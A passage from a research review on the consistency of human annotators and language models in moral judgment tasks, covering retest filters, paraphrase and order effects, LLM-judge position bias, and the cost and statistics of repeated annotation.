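They interpret a low ratio as showing stable preferences. But the prompts within a theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. Suppose one annotator rates every question about reactors around 90, while another gives 10 to a student's question about control rods and 95 to a request for help with sabotage. The first gets the lower ratio, so the filter would favour the annotator who ignores the difference between the prompts.

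Annotators with low ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable annotators are more permissive. The difference may instead arise because people who condemn a whole topic get low ratios and high averages, while people who distinguish between requests get high ratios and low averages.

To simulate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Drawing only from the half of annotators with low ratios changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the half with high ratios changed 11. The published 18.6% appears to combine both counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Filtering out the inconsistent half would change only 17 verdicts, or 11%. The paper does not compare this with removing a random half, which might also have changed some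 close verdicts.

The researchers suggest that developers could also give inconsistent annotators less weight when training a reward model, the part of RLHF that learns to predict people's ratings. They did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve one.

### Two planned checks from late 2026

Two studies from late 2026 built repeats into their annotation, although neither is about moral questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, and one answer in each pair used such facts. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

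| First judgment | Same answer preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

With so few comparisons, chance could account for the difference between strong and slight preferences. The 59% is also further above guessing than a 50% baseline would suggest, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

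The researchers nevertheless cited the low figure as their reason for dropping all the slight preferences. Dropping these and the ties left 291 of 821 judgments for building and testing their model. This filter selects labels by how strongly people said they felt, and no label was dropped because its annotator had changed it. If the retest figures hold for everyone, the filter kept many strong preferences that people would change, and most of the slight ones it discarded are ones they would repeat. The researchers only reported the results of the repeats, and 77 of the 87 participants took no part in them.

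The model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching people's own consistency of 73.9%. That comparison is too flattering, because a model could score higher than people's self-agreement. If people are equally inconsistent on every judgment, self-agreement of 73.9% means that they give their usual answer about 85% of the time, ignoring ties, and a model that always predicted that answer would be right equally often. The limit would be as low as 74% only if some judgments were fixed and the rest were coin flips.

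Qiu and colleagues used repeats only to report how consistent their annotators were, and removed nothing because of the results. Each of the eight annotators saw three pairs of chatbot answers a second time, after at least 12 other items and with the two answers swapped. They rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5. Across the 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

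The short delay probably explains part of this consistency. Swapping the answers added little to the test, because the positions of two texts shouldn't affect a rating of their similarity. Swapping would have been more useful in the memory study, where people had to choose between the answers, but that paper does not report it.

The annotators agreed with each other far less about meaning than about form, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance much as kappa does) of 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Yet they repeated their own ratings of meaning at least as often as their ratings of form, so they may have had different but steady standards, which agreement between annotators could not have shown.

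## Paraphrased and reordered moral questions put to language models

A language model, unlike a person, can answer the same moral question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers. Researchers now routinely reword and reorder the questions they give models, but the people who label the same kinds of questions still usually see each one only once.

### One dilemma in six forms

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with MoralChoice, introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. It has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offers two actions. Human annotators marked which moral rules, such as "do not kill", each action would break, while the models chose between the actions.

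The models answered three kinds of question about each scenario. The first asked the model to choose A or B, the second asked it to repeat the action it preferred, and the third asked whether it preferred one action to the other, yes or no. Each question presented the actions in both orders, which made six forms. The researchers sampled several answers to each form and worked out which action the model chose in each answer.

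The *action likelihood* is the average, over the six forms, of the share of answers that choose a given action. The *consistency score* measures how similar those six shares are:

consistency = 1 − [H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the six forms]

Here p is the share for one form, p̄ is the action likelihood, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it splits evenly. Four invented models show how the two scores work together:

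| Invented model | Chooses action 1 when listed first | Chooses action 1 when listed second | Action likelihood | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses action 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Leans towards action 1, less so when it is second | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always chooses whatever is first | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The last two models have the same action likelihood, and only the consistency score separates them. But the coin-flipper's consistency is perfect because its answers are equally random in every form of the question, so a high score doesn't mean that a model would repeat its answer. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report uncertainty as well.

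Most of the 28 models tested chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, though some were uncertain even in clear scenarios because their answers depended on the wording. The contrast between clear and ambiguous scenarios still holds for Google's Gemma-4 4B, a recent small model. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that swapping the two actions changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios and 1.2% of clear ones.

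Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) used paraphrases instead of fixed templates in *SaGE*. Their Moral Consistency Corpus holds 50,000 moral questions, models' free-text answers, and the rule of thumb behind each answer. The SaGE score (Semantic Graph Entropy) links the rules a model gives for paraphrases of one question by how similar their meanings are, then measures how scattered the rules are. The score suits questions that models tend to answer with an explanation instead of a choice between A and B. However, it depends on automated similarity estimates, which were only a rough guide when researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for matching prompts. Bonagiri and colleagues also applied the score to two general benchmarks and concluded that accuracy and consistency are independent problems.

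### Which changes flip a verdict

A much larger test used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum that also supplied Scruples. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had one model alter each post in 11 ways, then asked four others from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone, or no one, or give no verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

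| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edit, such as a trivial detail added or a sentence removed | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark added, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
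| Open-ended advice instead of a verdict | 55.0% |

Small edits probably flip a few more verdicts than chance alone would, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the flips largely to noise. They note that three runs on the same unaltered post were not unanimous for 8.3% of posts. But a flip means that one new verdict differs from the most common of those three. If a model's verdicts vary between two options, a new run will differ from the most common verdict only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree, so chance alone would flip about 3% to 6% of verdicts. The effect of edits is probably largest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% was nearly double its share of posts without unanimity.

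The researchers conclude that models are sensitive to point of view. But the original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version mainly removed the forum's vocabulary and changed the closing question from "Am I the asshole?" to "Am I at fault?". Those changes flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and moving to the third person added only six percentage points. The two questions also differ in meaning, since someone can be at fault for a small mistake without having behaved badly overall. Some of these flips may therefore be reasonable, as when people judge an act "wrong" but not "blameworthy".

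They also conclude that the way researchers ask for a verdict matters more than how they tell the story. But the last three rows of the table are hard to compare with the others because they come from 100 posts chosen so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these flipped least, while verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most. A sample with more of the verdicts that flip often will show more flips whatever the change. The 55% also includes cases where the model gave advice without blaming anyone, and a classifier had to infer the verdict from free text. Two people who did the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

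### Can exact repeats predict the flips?

If exact repeats revealed which items are fragile, a researcher could save the paraphrases for those. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unaltered posts 15 times through each model and measured how spread out the verdicts were:

normalised entropy = −Σ p ln p / ln 5

where p is the share of runs that gave each of the five verdicts. The score is 0 if all 15 runs agree, and about 0.4 if ten give one verdict and five another. Posts with higher scores flipped more often when altered. The predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% at a score of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4, depending on the model.

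The correlations between this score and the flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower range is safer to use because that analysis excluded the baseline verdict's run when measuring uncertainty. Repeated runs are therefore a useful but weak guide to which verdicts will stay the same when a question is reworded.

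Repeated runs don't reliably show which models are steady. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of posts, the highest rate of the four models. But when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, 39% of its verdicts changed, compared with 19% for DeepSeek V3, which had been the least consistent across repeated runs. The 39% and 19% figures each come from only 100 posts, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

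Four models that write out their reasoning before answering still changed between 17% and 23% of their verdicts. They were least consistent on the posts where they reconsidered, probably because those posts were harder.

### When the paraphrases argue different sides

A paraphrase check depends on the quality of its paraphrases. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78% when models judge the same scenario under the same ethical theory. For each of four scenarios, they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts. The researchers then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs.

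The 78% figure comes from one scenario under one theory, where seven of the nine pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted.

Even that figure is hard to interpret. The scenario behind the 78% is about a woman with dementia who keeps asking where her dead husband is. One prompt says that lying to her violates the duty to tell the truth, and asks whether "this" is morally correct. Another says that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and asks the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent model could well answer them differently.

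The rule for counting contradictions was also strict. In the worked example, Llama 3.1 8B replied to one prompt that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and to the other that it depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but most readers would find the answers compatible. The study shows that models follow the considerations a prompt raises, but it doesn't measure how often they would contradict themselves if the wording were neutral.

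### Models and people on the same questionnaire

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, along with reworded versions of every item. They also had 144 Americans answer both versions in one sitting, to provide a human baseline for judging the models' consistency rather than to clean up a dataset. This is one of the few studies to give the same people both original and paraphrased moral items.

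The models' average results on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were:

| Change | Answers that stayed the same | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Item reworded | 63% | 41% and 85% |
| Answer options reversed | 58% | 40% and 72% |
| "Your answer:" changed to "Your answer?" | 88% | 61% and 97% |

Most answers were on a six-point scale, and a one-point difference counted as a change. Roughly one answer in eight changed when the question was repeated almost exactly, with only new punctuation.

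Jung and colleagues call the models' consistency acceptable for rewording and low for reversed options, but on this questionnaire the two results are only five points apart. On the racism questionnaire the averages are equal, and on the sexism one the models did better with reversed options. The verdicts differ because the researchers applied different standards. They compared the rewording results with the human answers, and nearly all models fell within the human range. For reversed options they expected almost no change, because earlier research had found that reversal has little effect on people, but they did not test this on their own participants.

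The human range was also wide, since it excluded only outliers. A model that kept 41% of its answers on the moral questionnaire still seems to have fallen inside it, so some people must have changed a large share of theirs. This fits the finding that when people judged dilemmas twice, half the ratings changed but far fewer switched sides.

The questionnaire was uninformative about the models, even though their answers were moderately consistent. The researchers also asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. For each of the five moral foundations, models that endorsed it more strongly on the questionnaire were barely more likely, or even less likely, to give advice in line with it.

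### Steady answers that depend on position

Companies often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges on general tasks, not moral ones. They repeated comparisons to see whether the verdict stayed the same, and swapped the two answers to see whether their order affected it.

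One judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 on repeats, the highest in the study. It also had the worst position bias, at 0.192, measured as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position. Excluding ties, one position won about 69% of comparisons when it should have won half.

The 0.192 is easily mistaken for the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, but that share should be higher. When a judge sees a pair in both orders and sticks to its choice, each position wins once. A surplus of wins for one position can come only from pairs on which that position won both times, and on each of those pairs the judge has reversed itself. Without ties, this means

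share of pairs reversed ≥ 2 × position bias

which is 38% for Qwen 3 8B. Ties make the rule approximate. For another judge, Llama 3.3 70B, it gives 11%, while the reported figure is 8%.

The near-perfect score on repeats is weak evidence of stability, because the researchers set the models to choose their most likely output every time, which makes them almost deterministic. Only swapping the order of the answers could reveal a habit of choosing by position, as with an annotator who always clicks the top button.

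Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004) had almost no position bias. But among the 16 judges tested for reversals, the median reversal rate rose from 9% on one benchmark to 17% on a harder one, so a judge that rarely reverses on easy items may still do so on difficult ones.

### Training a model to argue, and what it learned

None of these studies shows what happens when someone tries to make a model's moral verdicts more stable. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues came close, hoping that a model trained to argue well about moral dilemmas would also judge them better.

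The researchers extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program confirmed that 156 of them presented two duties that could not both be met. The researchers combined each of these with five ethical theories, and Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments for each combination. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders and chose the better one. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won most often, with a penalty for length. It did not reward correct moral verdicts, or verdicts that stayed the same when the options were reordered.

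| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when options swap, ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Same test, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
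| Preference changes when two arguments swap places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

The trained model wrote "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons beginning with "because". Its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. Two further training runs, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, again produced steadier verdicts and lower accuracy.

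A model's verdicts can become more stable without becoming better. Suppose a model gives a 52% probability to telling a white lie and 48% to not telling it, and listing an option first adds five percentage points to that option. The model will choose to lie only when that option is listed first. If training raises the 52% to 70%, the model will choose to lie in either order. But the training added no information about whether lying is right, and if the original preference was mistaken, the model now makes that mistake in both orders.

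Consistency in one respect also didn't carry over to others. The test for siding with the narrator is a consistency check, because the model is given each party's account of the same quarrel and contradicts itself if it sides with both. Training barely changed the results of this test. The model became more sensitive to order when it compared two arguments instead of two actions. Calling a model "consistent" therefore means little unless the researcher says which change left the answers the same.

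Without any training, putting four randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt cut reversals on ambiguous scenarios to 4.3%, a lower rate than training produced. With random examples in the prompt, the model also accepted the user's framing in 81% of advice posts, up from 5%.

The experiment doesn't show whether the steadier verdicts were better or worse, because they were about ambiguous scenarios with no agreed answer, and the accuracy figure comes from fables. Choosing the moral of a fable is also partly a reading test, and its answer key comes from human labels with no reported repeat annotation. The results do show that a model can pass an order check far more often while its performance on a related moral task gets slightly worse. They come from one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

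### What this means for filtering human labels

The same experiment contains evidence that filtering a model's labels, as distinct from training the model, can help. Before training their model, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had it choose the better argument in 15,000 pairs, showing it each pair in both orders, and compared its choices with people's ratings of the arguments. When the model chose the same argument both times, it matched the human preference in 78.5% of those pairs.

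When it reversed, it must have matched in one order and not in the other, so those choices were right exactly half the time. If f is the share of pairs that reverse and a is the accuracy on the rest, then

gain in accuracy from filtering = f × (a − ½)

Excluding ties, f was 31%. Using one order and keeping every pair would have given an accuracy of about 70%, and filtering raised this by nearly nine percentage points. For a larger version of the model, which reversed on only 10% of pairs, the gain was about three points. About a fifth of the choices that passed the filter still disagreed with people's choices.

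The same arithmetic applies to a person who answers a two-option question in both orders, provided the question has a right answer. Dropping answers that change when the order does will then improve the labels, as long as the remaining answers are right more than half the time. On contested questions there is no accuracy to improve, so a filter can at most leave answers that represent people's views more faithfully.

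The warning from the training experiment applies more directly once annotators know that consistency counts. If a project pays a bonus for matching earlier answers, or drops annotators who don't match them, the easiest response is to adopt a simple rule and stick to it. Someone choosing between kidney patients could always pick the one with more years to gain and never contradict themselves. In the kidney study, the people with the steadiest answers relied on the fewest facts, even without a bonus. A dataset builder who uses repeated questions as a filter should avoid announcing them, and should test the filtered labels against something other than consistency, such as a set of clear cases or the reasons annotators give.

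## What the checks cost and what a filter removes

Dataset builders who want to filter on repeated questions must first pay annotators to answer them. For a dataset of 10,000 short items, each labeled by five annotators, the 50,000 labels take about 139 hours and cost $1,667, assuming ten seconds a label and $12 an hour. Both assumptions are realistic for short items. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour, and participants in the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues averaged 8.5 seconds on a repeated kidney comparison.

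| Plan | Labels | Cost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone once | 50,000 | $1,667 | |
| Repeat 500 labels chosen at random | 50,500 | $1,683 | $17 |
| Repeat a tenth of the labels | 55,000 | $1,833 | $167 |
| Repeat everything once | 100,000 | $3,333 | $1,667 |
| Show every annotator two wordings in two orders | 200,000 | $6,667 | $5,000 |

The cost in every row rises in proportion to the time each item takes to read and judge. If a Reddit story takes a minute, the cost is $10,000 in the first row and $40,000 in the last.

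Five hundred repeated annotations are enough to estimate how often annotators as a group contradict themselves. If the true reversal rate is 14%, a random sample of 500 will usually give an estimate within three percentage points of it, provided the repeats come from many annotators and items.

Judging individual annotators takes more data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and think a reliable estimate of one person's consistency needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. At those rates, an annotator has to label roughly 190 to 400 items. Moral Machine visitors judged 13 accidents each, and the people who rated offensive comments for Davani and colleagues saw about 35. Even with 20 repeats, a rule that drops anyone whose answers match on fewer than 15 will keep about 2% of people who answer at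 random and wrongly drop about 6% of people who give their usual answer 92% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the checks into three levels, which add 5–10%, 15–25% and at least 50% to the cost of annotation. Their other figures don't quite match these ranges. The worked example for the middle level adds only 7–10%, and they say elsewhere that the top level roughly doubles the cost. The example assumes 50 cents a label, compared with about three cents here, so the percentages apply to other projects better than the dollar amounts do.

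Dataset builders can test wording without buying extra labels by showing half the annotators one version of each item and half the other. This measures the average effect of rewording across the dataset, but with only five people judging each item, it can't show which items are sensitive to wording. Detecting a 20-point effect on a single item would take nearly 100 people per wording.

Somebody also has to write the second version of each item. Ghafouri and colleagues allow two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs of wordings, or 7 to 14 seconds a pair. That might be enough for rewording "Is this response helpful?", but it is far too little for a moral case in which one word can change what matters. At five minutes a pair and $30 an hour, paraphrases for all 10,000 items would cost $25,000, fifteen times as much as the original labels. A language model could write the drafts, but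 checking them would still cost $2,000 if two people, each paid $12 an hour, spent 30 seconds on every pair. It makes more sense to paraphrase a few hundred items carefully.

### Paying for people who do not come back

Almost no annotators drop out when an item is repeated in the same session, but when the repeat is on another day, some of the money goes to annotators who never return.

| Study | What counts as finishing | Started | Finished | Share |
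|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments in two languages | Two sessions, two to eight weeks apart | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Kidney patients, Boerstler's Study One | Half the answers from ten sessions | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| Kidney patients, Boerstler's Study Two | Half the answers from ten sessions | 82 | 52 | 63% |
| Six dilemmas | Two sessions, a week apart | 461 | 288 | 62% |
| Six dilemmas | Three sessions, a week apart | 461 | 241 | 52% |
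| Four language tasks | Two rounds, two weeks apart | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| Kidney patients, Keswani | Three of five sessions | 1,410 | 404 | 29% |

The losses include people who failed attention checks as well as people who left. Some of those who remained didn't complete everything. In Boerstler's two experiments, 57% and 35% gave all 600 answers, and only 9% of Keswani's participants completed all five sessions.

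Recruitment may explain part of the gap between the kidney studies. Boerstler and colleagues used the platform Prolific and accepted only people with at least 50 earlier submissions and an approval rating of at least 98%, while Keswani and colleagues recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. Experienced workers with a rating to protect are probably more likely to return, but they are also a narrower group.

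Drop-out makes repeated annotation more expensive. In the dilemma study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid for 461 first sessions and 356 second ones and got 288 usable pairs, or 2.8 paid sessions per pair. At that rate, a usable repeat for all 50,000 labels would cost about $4,700 rather than $3,333. Some of that money still buys useful data, since a builder can keep the single answers of attentive people who left.

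Amidei proposes a check that avoids the cost of a retest and the tiredness and carelessness that a longer task brings. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so a dataset builder can arrange comparisons in threes and look for people who prefer C to A instead. But when ties are not allowed, six of the eight ways to answer the three comparisons are consistent, so someone answering at random passes 75% of the time. Amidei accepts that the measure doesn't suit such tasks. If annotators may call a tie, the figure falls to 48%. The kidney studies and the Moral Machine both forced a choice, so repeating a question would have been a better check for them, because it catches a random answerer half the time.

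### A second answer or a second person

The $167 that repeats a tenth of the labels would also buy 5,000 labels from new people. Which is the better purchase?

Suppose the aim is to estimate what share of a population would say yes to an item. Some of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from individuals who waver. If ρ is the share that comes from lasting differences, two answers from one person carry as much information as

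2 / (1 + ρ)

answers from different people. When ρ is 0, everyone leans the same way and a repeat is as good as a new person. When ρ is 1, everyone is perfectly steady and a repeat adds nothing.

The studies of repeated labels supply the missing number, because

ρ = 1 − (disagreement with oneself / disagreement with others)

That makes ρ 0.29 for the hateful comments and 0.62 for the kidney comparison that split people 53% to 47%. Two answers from one person therefore count as 1.55 answers from different people in the first case and 1.23 in the second, so a repeat added about half as much information as a new person for the comments and a quarter as much for the kidney comparison. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), an image-labelling study, found a similar pattern. People's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their own scores from five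 months earlier and 0.67 with other people's, so a new person added more information than a repeat.

A new person is always at least as useful as a repeat for estimating the average, but calculating ρ requires some repeats. A modest sample is enough, so repeating a tenth makes more sense than repeating everything.

The money could instead go toward labeling new items. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, to find the more accurate of two classifiers (models that sort items into two groups), a fixed budget is best spent on one label each for as many items as possible. Averaging several labels per item makes each item's label more reliable, but labeling more items improves the comparison more.

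That holds when a model gets credit for matching a single answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between a model that answers as the annotators do and a slightly worse one, using patterns of disagreement from real datasets. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, give the smallest budgets that showed the difference reliably:

| Dataset | Scoring against the most common label | Scoring against the whole spread of labels |
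|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, one per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, one per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensive comments, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, two per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

A dataset of majority verdicts should therefore have many items, and a dataset about how opinion divides should have many annotators per item. Most moral datasets have three to five labels per item, which by these figures suits neither purpose well.

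The right-hand column needs some caution because a thousand labels at 120 per item cover only eight comments. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but it is too few to represent what people find toxic. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that up to 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible, but at 100 per item a thousand labels would cover only ten items, which is also too few to be representative.

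These simulations also assume that every answer comes from a different person. Real annotators carry their habits from item to item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) includes these habits, the best number of people per item rises from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments. Five annotators who label an entire dataset give it less variety than five new people for each item would.

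Other work supports spreading labels across more items. In three collections of emotion labels, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra label on an item helps to predict a panel's labels. The second extra label helped only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a labeling budget evenly across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and clearly at 14 of them.

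Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained models on pictures of handwritten digits after adding wrong labels on purpose. The more wrong labels there were, the more it helped to relabel old pictures instead of adding new ones. However, their extra labels were independent draws, so they resemble a new person's answers more than repeat answers from someone with fixed habits.

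### What one retest lets through

A filter can only act on what the repeats reveal. Suppose an annotator faces a yes-or-no item and gives their usual answer with probability p each time, independently. They give the same answer twice if both answers are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so

chance of passing one retest = p² + (1 − p)²

and the chance of giving the same answer through k retests is p^(k+1) + (1 − p)^(k+1).

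| Chance of the usual answer | Passes one retest | Passes two | Passes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin-flipper) | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 70% | 58% | 37% | 25% |
| 92% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One retest barely distinguishes someone who answers at random from someone who favors one answer 70% of the time. A filter that drops a label if the annotator reverses it once would remove about one in seven dilemma judgments, a quarter of the labels on hateful comments, and up to a fifth of close decisions about who should receive a kidney.

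How much a retest filter helps depends on where the reversals come from. A 14% reversal rate would occur if everyone gave their usual answer with a probability of about 0.92. It would also occur if 28% of people answered by coin flip and the other 72% never changed, because half of the coin-flippers would reverse. In the first case, keeping only answers that match on a single retest cuts the share of unusual answers from about 8% to less than 1%. In the second, it removes half of the coin-flip answers, and the other half still make up 16% of the remaining labels.

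A third asking seems the obvious way to find out which world the annotators live in, but on a single item it can't:

| What the builder sees | Everyone at p = 0.92 | 28% coin-flippers, the rest steady |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers in two askings | 14% | 14% |
| Same answer in three askings | 79% | 79% |
| Two of each answer in four askings | 3% | 10.5% |
| Reversals on both of two repeated items | 2% | 7% |

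The chance that three answers are not all the same is 3p(1 − p), which is always 1.5 times the chance that two answers differ. Asking a third time therefore adds no information about how inconsistency is distributed across people. If the builder already knows that some people answer at random, a third answer does help identify them. In the second world, 16% of people who give the same answer twice are answering at random, compared with 9% of those who give the same answer three times. Asking a third time also shows whether a change of mind lasted, which is how Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used it.

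Asking a fourth time distinguishes the two cases, because people with a strong lean rarely split their answers evenly, while people with no lean often do. Repeating a second item also works and costs less, provided the same people answer at random on both items.

The six-item dilemma study rules out the possibility that 28% of participants flipped coins on every dilemma while the rest were steady. In that case, about 72% would have reversed on none of the dilemmas between the first two sessions, but only 46% did. Different people may still have been guessing on different dilemmas. The kidney data are more informative because each pair was shown 10 to 20 times. If everyone had wavered equally, at most about 13 of the 52 participants would have been perfectly stable on a given close call, and almost no one would have scored below 70%. If all the instability had come from coin-flippers, more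 than 30 would have been perfectly stable. In fact, 15 to 23 never changed their answer, and eight or nine scored below 70%. The group therefore included some people with firm answers, some who were nearly guessing, and many who leaned toward one answer. A filter based on one repeat will leave a fair number of guesses in such a group.

### How filtering thins out the close calls

How often annotators change their answers also depends on the item. In this invented example, 1,000 labels come from easy, moderately hard and close cases, and the builder keeps a label only if the annotator gives the same answer when asked again.

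| Cases | Chance of the usual answer | Before | After one retest | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 500 (50%) | 480 (58%) | 471 (63%) |
| Middling | 90% | 300 (30%) | 246 (30%) | 219 (29%) |
| Close | 60% | 200 (20%) | 104 (13%) | 56 (8%) |
| Total | | 1,000 | 830 | 746 |

Close calls fall from 20% of the labels to 12.5% after one retest and about 8% after two. Every annotator followed the same rule throughout, and none was careless.

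The filter also raises test scores without improving the model. A model that always predicts the usual answer matches 88% of the labels before filtering, 96% after one retest and 98% after two.

A stability filter can also make a close call look more one-sided than it is. Suppose every annotator has a 60% chance of answering yes to an item each time they see it. Among the labels that stay the same through one retest, 69% are yes, and after two retests 77% are. If instead 60% of annotators always answered yes and the rest always answered no, the filter would leave the share at 60%. The distortion is therefore worst on the items where people have the least firm views.

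The filter removes fewer close items when several people label each item and the builder publishes one verdict. With five annotators, a close item in this example keeps 2.6 labels on average after one retest, and only about one in 40 loses all five. The rest stay in the dataset, but their verdicts are based on fewer votes. Most items in Social Chemistry have one label, so dropping it would remove the item.

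Thresholds can make the shift worse. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, for example, collecting repeated ratings on clear cases, where any attentive annotator should agree, and then flagging gaps much larger than usual. Careful people vary more on close calls than on clear ones, so a threshold set on clear cases will flag some careful annotators because their items are difficult. It would be fairer to compare annotators on the same repeated items and to replace dropped labels with new labels for items of similar difficulty.

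### What passes every retest

An annotator who always blames the foreigner in a story passes every retest, so a stability filter slightly increases their influence. If one annotator in ten has a fixed prejudice like this and the others give their usual answer 90% of the time, the prejudiced annotator's share of the labels rises from 10% to 12% after one retest and to 13% after two.

Memory protects guesses in the same way. If a share m of annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, then

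observed reversal rate = (1 − m) × reversal rate without memory

If 40% of annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, a true rate of 14% changed answers looks like 8%, and the chance that someone answering by coin flip passes rises from 50% to 70%. Adding repeats in the same sitting doesn't help if annotators remember those too. A longer gap between repeats helps, but more annotators drop out, as described above.

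Stability and agreement filters don't remove errors that every annotator makes, such as reading "should she?" as a question about the law, so a filtered dataset can be more stable without being more accurate.

### What to do instead of deleting

Deletion works best when the bad annotators form a distinct group. Ghafouri and colleagues found no such group in PluriHarms, where annotators' inconsistency scores were spread continuously rather than in two clusters. Age, education, politics and several psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in score, so a builder couldn't have used them to screen people in advance. The inconsistency score is a doubtful measure of stability, but the dilemma study found no distinct group either, so any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

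A builder can give less weight to inconsistent annotators instead of dropping them. If someone matches their own answers at rate a, a simple weight is 2a − 1. Someone who answers by coin flip gets 0, someone who always repeats their answers gets 1, and someone with an 86% match rate gets 0.72. With 20 repeats, though, an estimated match rate of 86% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

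Weighting annotators doesn't change the balance of easy and hard cases, as long as they all see a similar mix. Applying the same formula to items would reduce the influence of hard cases more than a filter would. In the invented example, annotators match themselves on 52% of close calls, so a filter keeps about half of those labels, but an item weight of 0.04 almost eliminates their influence.

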